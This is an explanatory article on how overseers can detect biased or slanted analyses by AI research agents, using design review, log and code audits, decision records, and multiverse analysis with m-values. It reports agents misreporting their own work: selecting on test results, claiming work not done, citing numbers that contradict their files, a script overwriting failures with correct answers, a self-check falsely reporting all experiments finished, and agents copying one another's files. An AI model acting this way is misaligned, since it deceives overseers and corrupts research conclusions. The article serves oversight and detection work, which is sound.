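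AI critics can also help before submission. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) presents a tool in which simulated participants complete a behavioral study and a critic model then lists errors in the questionnaire and gaps in the design. But the simulated responses give the researcher a preview of possible results, so reviewers should see the record of any such pilot.

### Shared habits and open-ended work

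A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent will probably treat the model's habitual choices as normal, so the evaluation plan in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* required AI reviewers from at least two model families other than the agent's. They saw only the finished paper, not the code or data. But models from different companies learn from much of the same scientific literature, so they may still accept the same bad conventions.

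Human experts can accept them too. Many antipsychotic trials took their dose ranges from the manufacturer's package insert, so even a questionable risperidone dose had an official source. A reviewer who asked only whether the dose followed standard practice would have approved it. Reviewers should ask for evidence that a choice is fair to both sides, even if many earlier studies made it.

Some research doesn't fit the format. JCR advises against Registered Reports for speculative questions, where some possible results would not be worth publishing. A study without a hypothesis can still fit, for instance if it measures the health of a marine ecosystem by a fixed method. But an agent looking for unexpected effects of tutoring can't specify its analysis until it has found something to analyze. The district could let the agent search half of the student records freely, and release the other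 half only after reviewers have approved a design to test what it found.

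## Checking the finished report against the record of the work

Reviewing a design in advance can catch an unfair comparison, but it can't show what the agent did once results started to come in. Many overseers also receive studies that nobody reviewed beforehand. They have the finished report and, if the operator agrees, the code and the log of the run. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 indicate that a reviewer can find little in the report alone and much more with the code and log.

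### What expert reviewers let through

In the persona experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs drew opposing conclusions from the same data. GPT-5.4, a different company's model, then reviewed all 160 reported analyses. For each one, it read a structured summary of the outcome, sample, adjustments and statistical model, with about as much detail as a typical article gives. It had to fail any analysis with an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 (86%), and the pass rate didn't differ significantly between opposing personas on any of the four questions.

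Human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged 40 of the analyses in the same way, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Three people reviewed each analysis, and a majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

The experts often disagreed. Their average agreement was 0.30 on AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when reviewers always agree. Individual reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average, so a score of 0.30 means that two of them gave the same verdict roughly 60% of the time. If reviewers had passed 69% of the analyses at random, two of them would have agreed about 57% of the time, and a majority of three would have passed 77%. The experts' 78% pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the analyses were sound, and much better evidence that this kind of review would not have stopped them.

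More careful reviewers would have had the same problem, because the summaries described only the chosen model and left out the other 99 that the agent had fitted. A reviewer who sees only a defensible choice has to approve it, even if the agent made it because the alternative gave an unwelcome answer.

### Peer review among 150 agents

If one analysis were the best, criticism and revision might lead agents toward it. Gao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, using 150 Claude Code agents and ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund. Each agent worked alone on six hypotheses about whether the market had changed. It then revised its report after written criticism from two AI reviewers, and again after seeing the five top-rated reports.

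Ninety agents measured trading volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of almost 5%. Both results were correct, because the fund's share price roughly doubled over the period.

*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports the spread of the estimates at each stage. The table gives the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points a year.

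| Hypothesis | Working alone | After AI review | After top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread (gross profit of those who supply the quotes) | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Price impact (how far trading moves the price) | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
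| Market efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk) | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |

The agents responded to the reviews, and 42% of them changed a measure. But they were about as likely to move away from the typical estimate as toward it.

The top-rated reports had a much larger effect, mostly because agents copied them. Four of the five reports measured price impact trade by trade, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to the trade-by-trade method. The five reports disagreed on how to measure trading volume. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches.

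When agents have read each other's reports, the fact that they agree is poor evidence for their conclusion. An overseer who receives ten matching reports should check whether the agents could see one another's work. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents found and copied other agents' files until the researchers isolated the agents.

### Catching selection on test results

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the record adds to the report. They looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write the paper. The faults were choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, reporting a flattering metric, and using test results to decide what to report. Both systems were given the task of sorting strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, which the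 researchers invented so that neither system could have seen it in training.

The last fault is the closest to p-hacking. Researchers are supposed to choose a method by its results on training and validation data, then score it once on separate test data. If they try many methods on the test data and report the best one, its score will usually be too high. This is seldom visible in an ordinary run, because a method that does well on validation data tends to do well on test data too.

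Luo and colleagues altered the scores to check whether a system was using test results to choose among candidate studies. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on every score. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test results would have kept choosing the same candidate.

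After the reversal, Agent Laboratory picked the top candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 picked the top candidate in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and the bottom candidate in 49%, up from zero.

The other tests found more carelessness than favoritism. When asked to choose four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2, however, tended to choose easy datasets if it could see the best previous score on each. Neither system trained on test data, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented set, and some of their papers did not mention the change. Three papers from The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a task where the researchers had scrambled 20% or 30% of the test labels, which should have made such a score impossible.

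The researchers then had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects for each fault. Half of the projects contained the fault.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), citing a 2026 publication by Luo and colleagues, reports that the auditor's overall accuracy was 53.7% with the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 81.5% with logs and code as well. When the fault was selection on test results, adding logs and code raised the share of faulty projects the auditor detected from 32% to 67%.

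The auditor may perform worse in practice than these rates suggest. Training on test data and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers inserted some examples by hand, and these may be easier to spot than natural faults. Faults may also be less common in practice than in the sample, where half the projects had one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 studies selected on test results. At the rates Luo and colleagues measured for this fault, the auditor would flag 67 of those studies and 243 of the 900 sound ones. Only 22% of its flags would be right, so a flag would be a reason for a person to check the log rather than proof of a fault.

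### Papers that contradict their own files

Newer agents still write papers that do not match their work. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared each paper with its code and logs.

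None of the papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 cases the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. The standard was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six agents passed on none.

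GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, so its grades were worth checking with another judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, so the ranking of companies held in this sample, but the number of failures depends heavily on which model grades the papers.

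Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They found 53 results without proper support, 47 of which were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported the baseline method's score as the new method's. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three.

Simply searching the files for a reported number will miss most such errors. In this sample, it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, so an overseer has to find out which run produced each number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 had proper support. But it certified only about a third of the supported numbers, so a person still has to check the rest before calling any of them false.

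Most of these defects are reporting errors, and they reveal little about design-level bias. The original judge recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the items that tested for it, either because the agents rarely did it or because the judge rarely recognized it. In InnovationEval, a different evaluation that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator corrected for this selection.

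Incomplete records were the most common problem in the study by Lee and colleagues. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the agent did not supply adequate files, such as a time-stamped plan, separate logs for each training run or a list of attempted work, even though the instructions had asked for them. It is safer to have the software that runs the agent save these files automatically.

### A ledger for 1.92 million numbers

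*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger project with better records, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

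The ledger did not prevent wrong interpretations. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Every number behind such a claim can be traceable and correct.

The agents also ran a journal, where reading a paper could be compared directly with checking its code. AI referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. When the journal's AI editor read the code of three waiting submissions, it found within 15 minutes that the code in all three didn't match the paper's claims. One script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer.

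A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Criticisms the referees had called major overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. The referees were right to rank the major criticisms higher overall, but their ratings were often wrong about individual criticisms. If a criticism can be tested by running code, an overseer should run that test before deciding how much the criticism matters.

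### Inspecting a single run

An overseer who has the plan, the code and the log can check for bias directly. The evidence should come from files the software produced during the run, because an agent's statement that it checked its work is unreliable. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that every planned experiment had finished. The program reported 41 out of 41, but it checked only the list of experiments the agent had launched, which omitted four in the plan.

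The overseer can start by counting the analyses. Suppose the report on the tutoring program describes one regression. The overseer searches the log for every time the agent saw the scores of tutored students next to those of other students. Tables of averages and plots count too, since a glance at a plot can influence a choice as much as a regression can. If the log shows 24 such occasions and six were repeats after a crash, that leaves 18 analyses. Some may be legitimate robustness checks, so the count alone doesn't prove p-hacking. But the report should have disclosed all 18, and the significance threshold should account for them. The model provider's usage bill and the data server's access records can reveal sessions that are missing from the log.

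The overseer then finds each departure from the plan and notes what the agent had seen by that time. The log of the invented tutoring study might reduce to this:

| Time | What the agent did | Results it had seen |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Locked a plan with the state examination as the outcome | None |
| 9:20 | Removed 12 duplicate student records | None |
| 10:05 | Ran the planned regression and found a gain of 0.6 points (95% interval −0.9 to 2.1) | The examination result |
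| 10:15 | Switched to the program's own quiz as "more sensitive" | The examination result |
| 10:30 | Ran the regression on the quiz and found a gain of 4.1 points (2.0 to 6.2) | Both results |
| 11:00 | Wrote a report with the 4.1-point gain as its headline | Both results |

The results can't have influenced the change at 9:20, though it could still be a mistake. The change at 10:15 came ten minutes after a disappointing result. The quiz may well be more sensitive, but that was equally true at 9:00, when the agent chose the examination.

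In the persona experiment, one agent accepted a small negative estimate that another explained away. An overseer can look for the same double standard within a single run by listing the results the agent set aside and checking whether its objections also applied to results it kept. Suppose the agent dropped a school where tutored students did worse, citing the 15% of attendance records that were missing, but kept a school where they did better and 18% were missing. The missing records can't explain both decisions. One such inconsistency could be a mistake, but if mistakes were equally likely to favor or disfavor tutoring, five out of five would favor it only about 3% of the time.

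Finally, the overseer applies the plan's decision rule to the result of the planned analysis. That analysis gave an estimate of 0.6 points, below the 2 points that the tutoring plan required for success. But the interval reaches 2.1, so the data don't rule out a useful gain and the verdict is "inconclusive". A headline saying either that the program works or that it doesn't would be wrong. This step takes a few minutes and needs only the plan and one output file, so an overseer with little time should do it first.

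Overseers shouldn't spend their time on the trivial mismatches that will turn up. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that generated 166 papers. Reviewers check each paper against its code, logs and raw data for eight kinds of failure. They note differences smaller than rounding error but do not escalate them.

### A short decision record

Logs can be too long for anyone to read in full. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 took a median of 4,409 recorded steps per paper. An operator can make inspection easier by requiring a decision record, with one short entry for each important fork, written when the agent makes the choice. The entry for the switch at 10:15 might look like this:

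| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Replace the state examination with the program's quiz as the main outcome |
| Alternatives | Keep the examination; report both |
| Results already seen | Examination: 0.6 points (−0.9 to 2.1) |
| Reason | The quiz follows the tutored material more closely |
| Effect on the verdict | Added at 10:30: from "inconclusive" to "works" |
| Files | The script and output for each outcome |

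The software should fill in the time, the results already seen and the file names, since the agent could get these wrong or leave them out. The overseer can then check a few entries against the log. Picking a few choices from the code and checking whether each has an entry is just as important, because an agent could accurately record its harmless decisions and omit the one that changed the verdict.

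### What the log leaves out

A log contains the analyses that an agent tried and dropped, but not the ones it never tried. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change by fitting a trend line over the ten years. In an earlier study of human finance researchers, 58% of teams used relative changes from one period to the next. The agents' instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have steered them toward trend lines. Someone who read all 150 logs would have found no abandoned attempt to use relative changes, so an overseer needs a separate list of defensible analyses to notice the gap.

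An agent could also skip an analysis because it expects an unwelcome result. If the tutoring agent predicts that a comparison with ordinary extra lessons would shrink the gain, it may never open the records of students who had those lessons. Its log would then look like the log of an agent that never thought of the comparison. Luo and colleagues warn that their audit may likewise miss misuse that leaves no trace in the logs.

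The reasons an agent gives in a log can be rationalizations. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 which found that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer, and work from 2026 indicating that research agents may defend explanations their own data contradict. A sensible reason in the log is therefore weak evidence that the agent chose fairly. A note such as "the examination result is disappointing, try the quiz" is stronger evidence of a slant, because an agent inventing an excuse would be unlikely to choose that one. The order of events is more reliable than either, provided the software recorded the times, and here it shows that the agent had already seen the examination result when it gave its reason at 10:15.

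## Multiverse analysis across every defensible choice

Even a complete log leaves out the analyses an agent never tried, but an overseer who has the data can run them. In a multiverse analysis, the overseer lists the defensible options for each decision in the analysis, runs every combination and reports all the results. Readers can then see whether the agent's reported result is typical or depends on a few choices. Most research teams used to lack the labor for a full multiverse analysis, but AI agents can now do the work for tens of dollars per study.

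### One study, 120 datasets

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* and applied it to a study that linked ovulation to women's votes in the 2012 US election. The study also reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. That result had a p-value of 0.012 in the first sample, of 275 women.

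Besides choosing the fertile days and which cycles to exclude, the original researchers had to decide how to estimate the start of the next cycle, whether to count a woman dating one partner as single, and whether to keep women who were unsure of their period dates. Steegen and colleagues listed alternatives for each choice. Where possible, they took these from the same researchers' other papers, so the researchers would probably have accepted them.

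The options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent, for example because they used a woman's own estimate of her cycle length in one step and a calculated length in another. Of the remaining 120, only 7 gave a significant result.

Results were more mixed in the study's second sample, of 502 women. For religiosity, social attitudes, voting and campaign donations, between 42% and 57% of 210 specifications were significant. Most of the split on social attitudes came from how women dating one partner were classified. The result was significant in nearly every specification that counted them as single, and in none that counted them as being in a relationship. More analysis can't settle which classification is right, but a future study could include a clearer question about relationships.

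Preregistration would not have exposed this problem, because a preregistered analysis path can still be arbitrary, and readers don't see the results that other paths would have produced.

### Drawing and testing the curve

Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a closely related method in *Specification Curve* (2015), later published as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). They include a specification only if it tests the same theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. For instance, the logarithms of *x* + 1 and *x* + 1.1 are effectively the same option, so including both would give it extra weight.

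The next step is to plot the estimates from smallest to largest, which gives the specification curve. Below each estimate, a column of dots marks the choices that produced it. If the dots for one option bunch at one end of the curve, that choice probably affects the estimate.

The last step tests the curve as a whole. Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to a study that claimed hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, of which 37 were significant. The specifications all use the same storms, so the usual formulas for independent tests don't apply. They therefore shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which removed any real link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. They repeated this 500 times. In 425 of those rounds, the shuffled names produced at least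 as many significant specifications as the real names had, so the p-value for the whole curve was 425/500, or 0.85.

Analyses can also agree on the direction of an effect by chance, because similar analyses of the same data tend to err in the same direction. In the hurricane data, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates pointed toward more deaths, but shuffled data produced a majority at least that lopsided about 16% of the time.

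A real effect produces a different pattern of results. In a field experiment on hiring, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names. Applicants with distinctively Black names received significantly fewer calls in 85 of 90 specifications, and the p-value for that count was below 0.002.

### Finding the fork that decides the result

For the invented tutoring study, suppose the district offered the program to individual students at random and an overseer finds four forks worth testing. There are three outcomes, two samples, four sets of adjustments and two ways to estimate the standard error, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 specifications. Suppose 36 of them, or 75%, show a significant gain. The overseer then counts the significant results separately for each option:

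| Fork | Option | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | State mathematics examination | 4 of 16 |
| | Program's own quiz | 16 of 16 |
| | Teachers' marks in mathematics | 16 of 16 |
| Sample | Students with complete records | 20 of 24 |
| | All students, with missing results estimated | 16 of 24 |
| Adjustment | None | 9 of 12 |
| | Previous score | 9 of 12 |
| | Previous score and family income | 9 of 12 |
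| | Previous score, family income and school | 9 of 12 |
| Standard error | Treats students as independent | 20 of 24 |
| | Allows for similarities between classmates | 16 of 24 |

The adjustments don't change the number of significant results. Changing the sample or the standard error moves the share of significant results by 17 percentage points, and changing the outcome moves it by 75. The overseer can therefore stop arguing about whether to adjust for family income and concentrate on the choice of outcome.

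Combinations of choices are also worth examining. Here, only four of the 16 results on the state examination are significant, and they come from the four analyses that both drop students with incomplete records and treat students as independent. A report could quote one of these four results and truthfully say that it holds under every set of adjustments.

The overseer can't tell from the grid which outcome to believe. The quiz favors the program, and teachers may give higher marks to students they know have had tutoring. If the district wants to know about the state examination, the relevant share is 25%, not 75%.

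### Agents that build the grid

In the 150-agent experiment on stock-market data, many agents duplicated one another's analyses. Gao and Xiao therefore designed a system that lists the forks once. It starts from a published paper with its data and code, and an agent first reproduces the main estimate. Four more agents then divide up the work:

1. One agent lists the forks and every plausible option, including options it suspects are wrong.
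2. Another rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It selects a grid of 100 to 250 specifications and fixes the method for calculating p-values.
3. A third writes and runs the code for the grid.
4. A fourth checks the code against the approved list and the data. If it finds a serious error, the code goes back for repair.

The second agent works before any alternative estimate exists, so it can't reject an option because of its result. Settling the p-value method at this stage matters as much as choosing the options. If a new law applies to whole states, for example, an analysis that treats every company as an independent case will make its estimate look more certain than it is, because all the companies in a state came under the law together.

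Gao and Xiao tested the system on ten studies from a leading management journal, using mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Running it cost $28 to $96 per paper and took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time. Across the ten papers, checks on the code exposed five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 lesser ones. One agent had built a placebo test that the real effect contaminated, which would have produced plausible but wrong numbers.

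The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers and then ran 1,755 specifications. It counted a specification as supporting a paper if the estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.05. Four of the papers show how differently a result can fare:

| Paper | Published sign | Published sign and significant | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Significance depends heavily on how the analysis defines the outcome |
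| C | 95% | 3% | The original p-value ignored that the treatment covered whole areas |
| E | 22% | 0% | The published sign came from comparisons with units that had already received the treatment |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the supporting specifications also found an "effect" before the treatment |

The median estimate in Paper C's grid was about 1.2 times the published one, so its 3% doesn't mean the estimate was wrong, but the study had much less statistical certainty than it reported. Almost half of Paper J's specifications support its conclusion, but this is weak support because 90 of those 91 failed the placebo test.

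Five of the ten papers made explicit claims about robustness that their own data did not support. One claimed that adjusting for the level at which the treatment was assigned made no difference, but every main result lost significance when the agents made that adjustment.

The model that builds the grid also affects the answer. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the procedure, it reached the same overall verdict as the Claude agents on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements came from the choice of p-value method. For Paper H, support was 0% with the first method and 38% with the second. The fourth disagreement, on Paper I, came from a fork that GPT-5.6 Sol left out, which was whether to adjust for trends that had begun before the treatment. It found 46% support, while the Claude agents had found 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of forks from several models.

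### What happened with 324 finance papers

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), Gao and Xiao applied a similar system to 324 papers. Each paper uses one of 13 natural experiments, which are outside events, such as a change in trading rules, that affect some companies and not others. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 took one main claim from each paper and estimated 62,409 specifications. In 306 of the papers, this claim was that the event had raised or lowered something.

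The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates for these claims (128 of the 305 with a published test). The other 58% were not necessarily wrong, because for most papers the agents had to rebuild the dataset from the published description, using newer versions of the databases. Where they found the original data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18 claims (83%), compared with 39% of the rest. In 87% of the failed reproductions where sample sizes could be compared, the agents' sample size differed from the published one by more than 1%.

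On average, 25% of a claim's specifications supported it, meaning that they had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. The median was 15%, and almost a quarter of the claims had no support. The sign alone matched the published one in an average of 68% of specifications. For the 16 papers that had reported no effect, an average of only 7% of specifications met the same test for support, so the grids separated the two kinds of claim to some extent.

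Failed reproductions account for part of the low average. Support was 41% for claims the agents had reproduced and 14% for the others. Strict validity rules account for less of it. In 259 of the 324 papers, the system had excluded at least one option the original authors had used. When Gao and Xiao restored those options in a second grid, average support rose only from 23% to 26% among the 251 claims that had one.

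Support also fell as the analysis moved further from the original. Among reproduced claims for which the agents could identify the exact original specification, that specification supported the claim in 81% of cases under the grid's p-value method. Average support was 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. Published robustness tables usually change one choice at a time, so they can make a result look more robust than it is.

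In 50 of the 306 claims (16%), a single choice decided the result. Gao and Xiao count a choice as decisive when at least half of the specifications support the claim under one option and no more than 10% do under another. In one paper about a state law, support for the claim was 100%, 81% or 2% depending on which of three modern estimation methods the agents used. Such a large difference almost never appeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the option labels. Across all the papers, the most influential choice was most often the definition of the outcome.

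The papers often gave readers no warning about the choices that most threatened their claims. For each paper, an agent picked four to six such choices and searched the text for any discussion of them. The authors did not discuss 42% of these 1,855 choices and gave a reason or a check for only 7%. However, the agent picked the choices after seeing the grid's results, and the authors may not have known which of their choices were risky. The coding is also uncertain. When a second AI coder reviewed 116 of the choices, it found no discussion of 34% of them, while the first coder had found none for 42%.

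### The human base rate

An overseer needs to know how often ordinary published findings hold up when reanalyzed before treating a fragile result as a sign of bias. The best evidence is from Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They selected 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and gave one claim from each, with the original data, to at least five independent analysts. 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses.

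The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses. In 24% they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% they found an effect in the opposite direction. All the analysts upheld the claim in only 34 of the 100 studies. They unanimously upheld nearly half of the claims from experiments, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies.

Disagreement was concentrated in certain studies. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, five out of five would agree in about 22% of studies (0.74<sup>5</sup>). The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that some claims hold up to reanalysis much better than others.

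The 74% can't be compared directly with the 25% from the finance papers. Each human analyst chose one preferred analysis, while the grids gave equal weight to every combination of options. The analysts had also read the original papers, which could have drawn them toward the same methods. Aczel and colleagues had excluded studies whose results they couldn't first reproduce, while the finance study included claims that the agents failed to reproduce. The finance study also covered a field that relies on observational data.

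Still, two-thirds of the published claims drew at least one dissent. If a few reasonable specifications contradict an AI agent's report, the result is uncertain, but the agent didn't necessarily slant it, since an honest agent can get a fragile result from one sensible analysis. A robust result doesn't rule out a slant either, because an agent that searches for a favorable answer can find one that holds up. Evidence of a slant has to come from how far the reported result stands out from the others, which the m-value measures, or from the record of how the agent chose it.

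The human research showed a small hint of bias. The median effect was 0.43 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.35 in the reanalyses. Aczel and colleagues note that the original authors may have favored larger effects, the analysts may have favored smaller ones, or both.

### How to slant a multiverse

Whoever chooses the specifications in the grid can change the share of supporting results without changing the data. Suppose a critic of the tutoring program starts with the grid in which 36 of 48 specifications are significant. The critic adds three poor outcome measures: a single examination question, a one-question survey about confidence, and the score on a five-minute warm-up exercise. Each measure adds 16 specifications, and none of the 48 new specifications is significant. The share of significant specifications falls from 75% (36 of 48) to 37.5% (36 of 96).

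A supporter of the program could do the reverse. Adding three slightly different versions of the program's quiz might produce 48 more significant results, which would raise support to 84/96, or 87.5%. In both cases the larger grid looks more thorough. Counting results separately for each outcome, as in the earlier table, guards against both, because the added measures can't change the 4 of 16 for the state examination.

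Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) explain in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that the share of specifications showing an effect is meaningful only if the options are about equally good, and that researchers often include options without showing that they are. If a grid has five forks with two options each, and one option is clearly better at every fork, only one of the 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option every time. With three options per fork, the share falls to 0.4%. The best analysis could then show a clear effect while the median specification shows almost none.

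Noisy measures are a common reason for this. Del Giudice and Gangestad discuss a study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology that included more than 15,000 measures built from a few questionnaire items each. They estimate that a full 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores is signal and the rest is noise. For a single item, the figure is about 0.14. Random noise in an outcome shrinks the standardized effect in proportion to the square root of the reliability, so the effect on one item would be

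$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14}{0.80}} \approx 0.42$$

times as large as the effect on the full questionnaire. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect with all 25 items. With a single item, its chance is only about 22%. A grid full of single items would make a real effect look fragile, even though every specification had measured the same thing and nobody had made a coding error.

Adjusting for a variable can also change what an analysis estimates. Suppose tutoring works partly by getting students to do more homework. An analysis that adjusts for homework time removes that part of the benefit, so it no longer estimates the full effect of tutoring. Del Giudice and Gangestad advise researchers not to put analyses with and without such an adjustment in the same grid. They recommend a grid when the options are interchangeable, a single choice when one option is clearly better, and an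 openly exploratory analysis when nobody knows whether the options are interchangeable.

That advice still requires judgment, and Simonsohn and colleagues accept that different experts will draw up different grids of analyses. But they argue that selective reporting is harder to hide when it involves whole families of analyses rather than individual ones. An overseer can make hiding it harder still by having someone other than the agent list the options, and by locking the list before anyone runs the analyses. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) recommends collecting the options from many researchers, so that no single person decides what to add or leave out.

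### One dataset behind every specification

A multiverse analysis varies the choices made after data collection, so all 48 tutoring specifications use the same students and comparison group. If the district had not offered tutoring at random, and the comparison group were students who had turned it down, the difference in motivation would affect all 48 results, and each could show a gain that tutoring did not cause.

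Testing the whole curve by shuffling would not reveal the mistake. Shuffling the label "tutored" among students breaks its link with motivation as well as with test scores, so the real data would still stand out from the shuffled data. The test would show that the two groups differ by more than chance, but not why. Shuffling was a fair test of the hurricane names' effect because any storm could have received any name, but students who choose tutoring are not interchangeable with students who refuse it.

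The placebo test that Paper J failed can expose some of these cases. The overseer runs the same specifications on an outcome from before the treatment, such as the change in scores during the year before tutoring began. If the students who later received tutoring were already improving faster, at least part of the later gain attributed to tutoring has another cause.

No such test can replace data that nobody collected. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their system can't recover unrecorded decisions about data collection or establish that a study measured what it claimed to. If the district never gave students ordinary extra lessons, no specification can use such students as the comparison group.

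## Judging whether reported results are unusual, singly and in series

A multiverse analysis gives an overseer many defensible results from the same data, which show where the agent's reported result falls in the range. If it falls near the middle, most analysts would have found something similar, but if it falls near the edge, the agent may have picked that analysis because of the answer it gave. Miao and colleagues, who ran the persona experiment, propose a measure of how far out a reported result lies.

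### The m-value

The m-value is the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one:

$$m = 2 \times \min\{\Pr(T \le t),\ \Pr(T \ge t)\}$$

Here *t* is the reported result, such as an estimate or a Z-statistic, and *T* is the result of a defensible analysis picked at random. The formula doubles the smaller of two shares, the share of defensible analyses with results at or below *t* and the share with results at or above *t*. The doubling allows for reported results that are unusually low or unusually high, as in a two-sided p-value.

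Suppose an overseer has 200 defensible analyses of the tutoring data, and four of them show a gain at least as large as the one the agent reported. The smaller share is 4/200, or 0.02, and the m-value is twice that, 0.04. This figure is rough, because even if the 200 analyses were independent draws, the true m-value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10.

A p-value is the chance that new data, analyzed the same way, would produce such a result if the program had no effect. The m-value instead varies the analysis while keeping the data fixed. With 50,000 students, the p-value can be tiny even if the result depends on one choice of outcome measure. Miao and colleagues call a result "analysis-fragile" if both values are small, and a "robust signal" if the p-value is small but the m-value is large.

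### Agentic Bootstrap

An m-value requires a large collection of defensible analyses, and human researchers seldom record the ones they tried and dropped. Miao and colleagues generate the collection with AI agents, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes two personas with opposing beliefs about the question and a neutral one with no stated belief.
2. Twenty agents per persona analyze the data independently, and each fits 100 models.
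3. The software logs every model, including those the agents don't report.
4. An AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors.
5. The remaining results form the reference distribution for the m-value.

The opposing personas widen the search, because a neutral agent might never try a measure that a committed one would look for. Agentic Bootstrap gives more weight to analyses that agents choose often, whereas a grid of specifications counts every combination of options once.

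For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 models for about $100, and 4,392 of the models passed the review. The middle 95% of their Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so an ordinary margin of error left out most of the uncertainty.

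Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams that had studied the same question. If those analyses had been random draws from the reference, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% overall and 40% among the statistically significant analyses.

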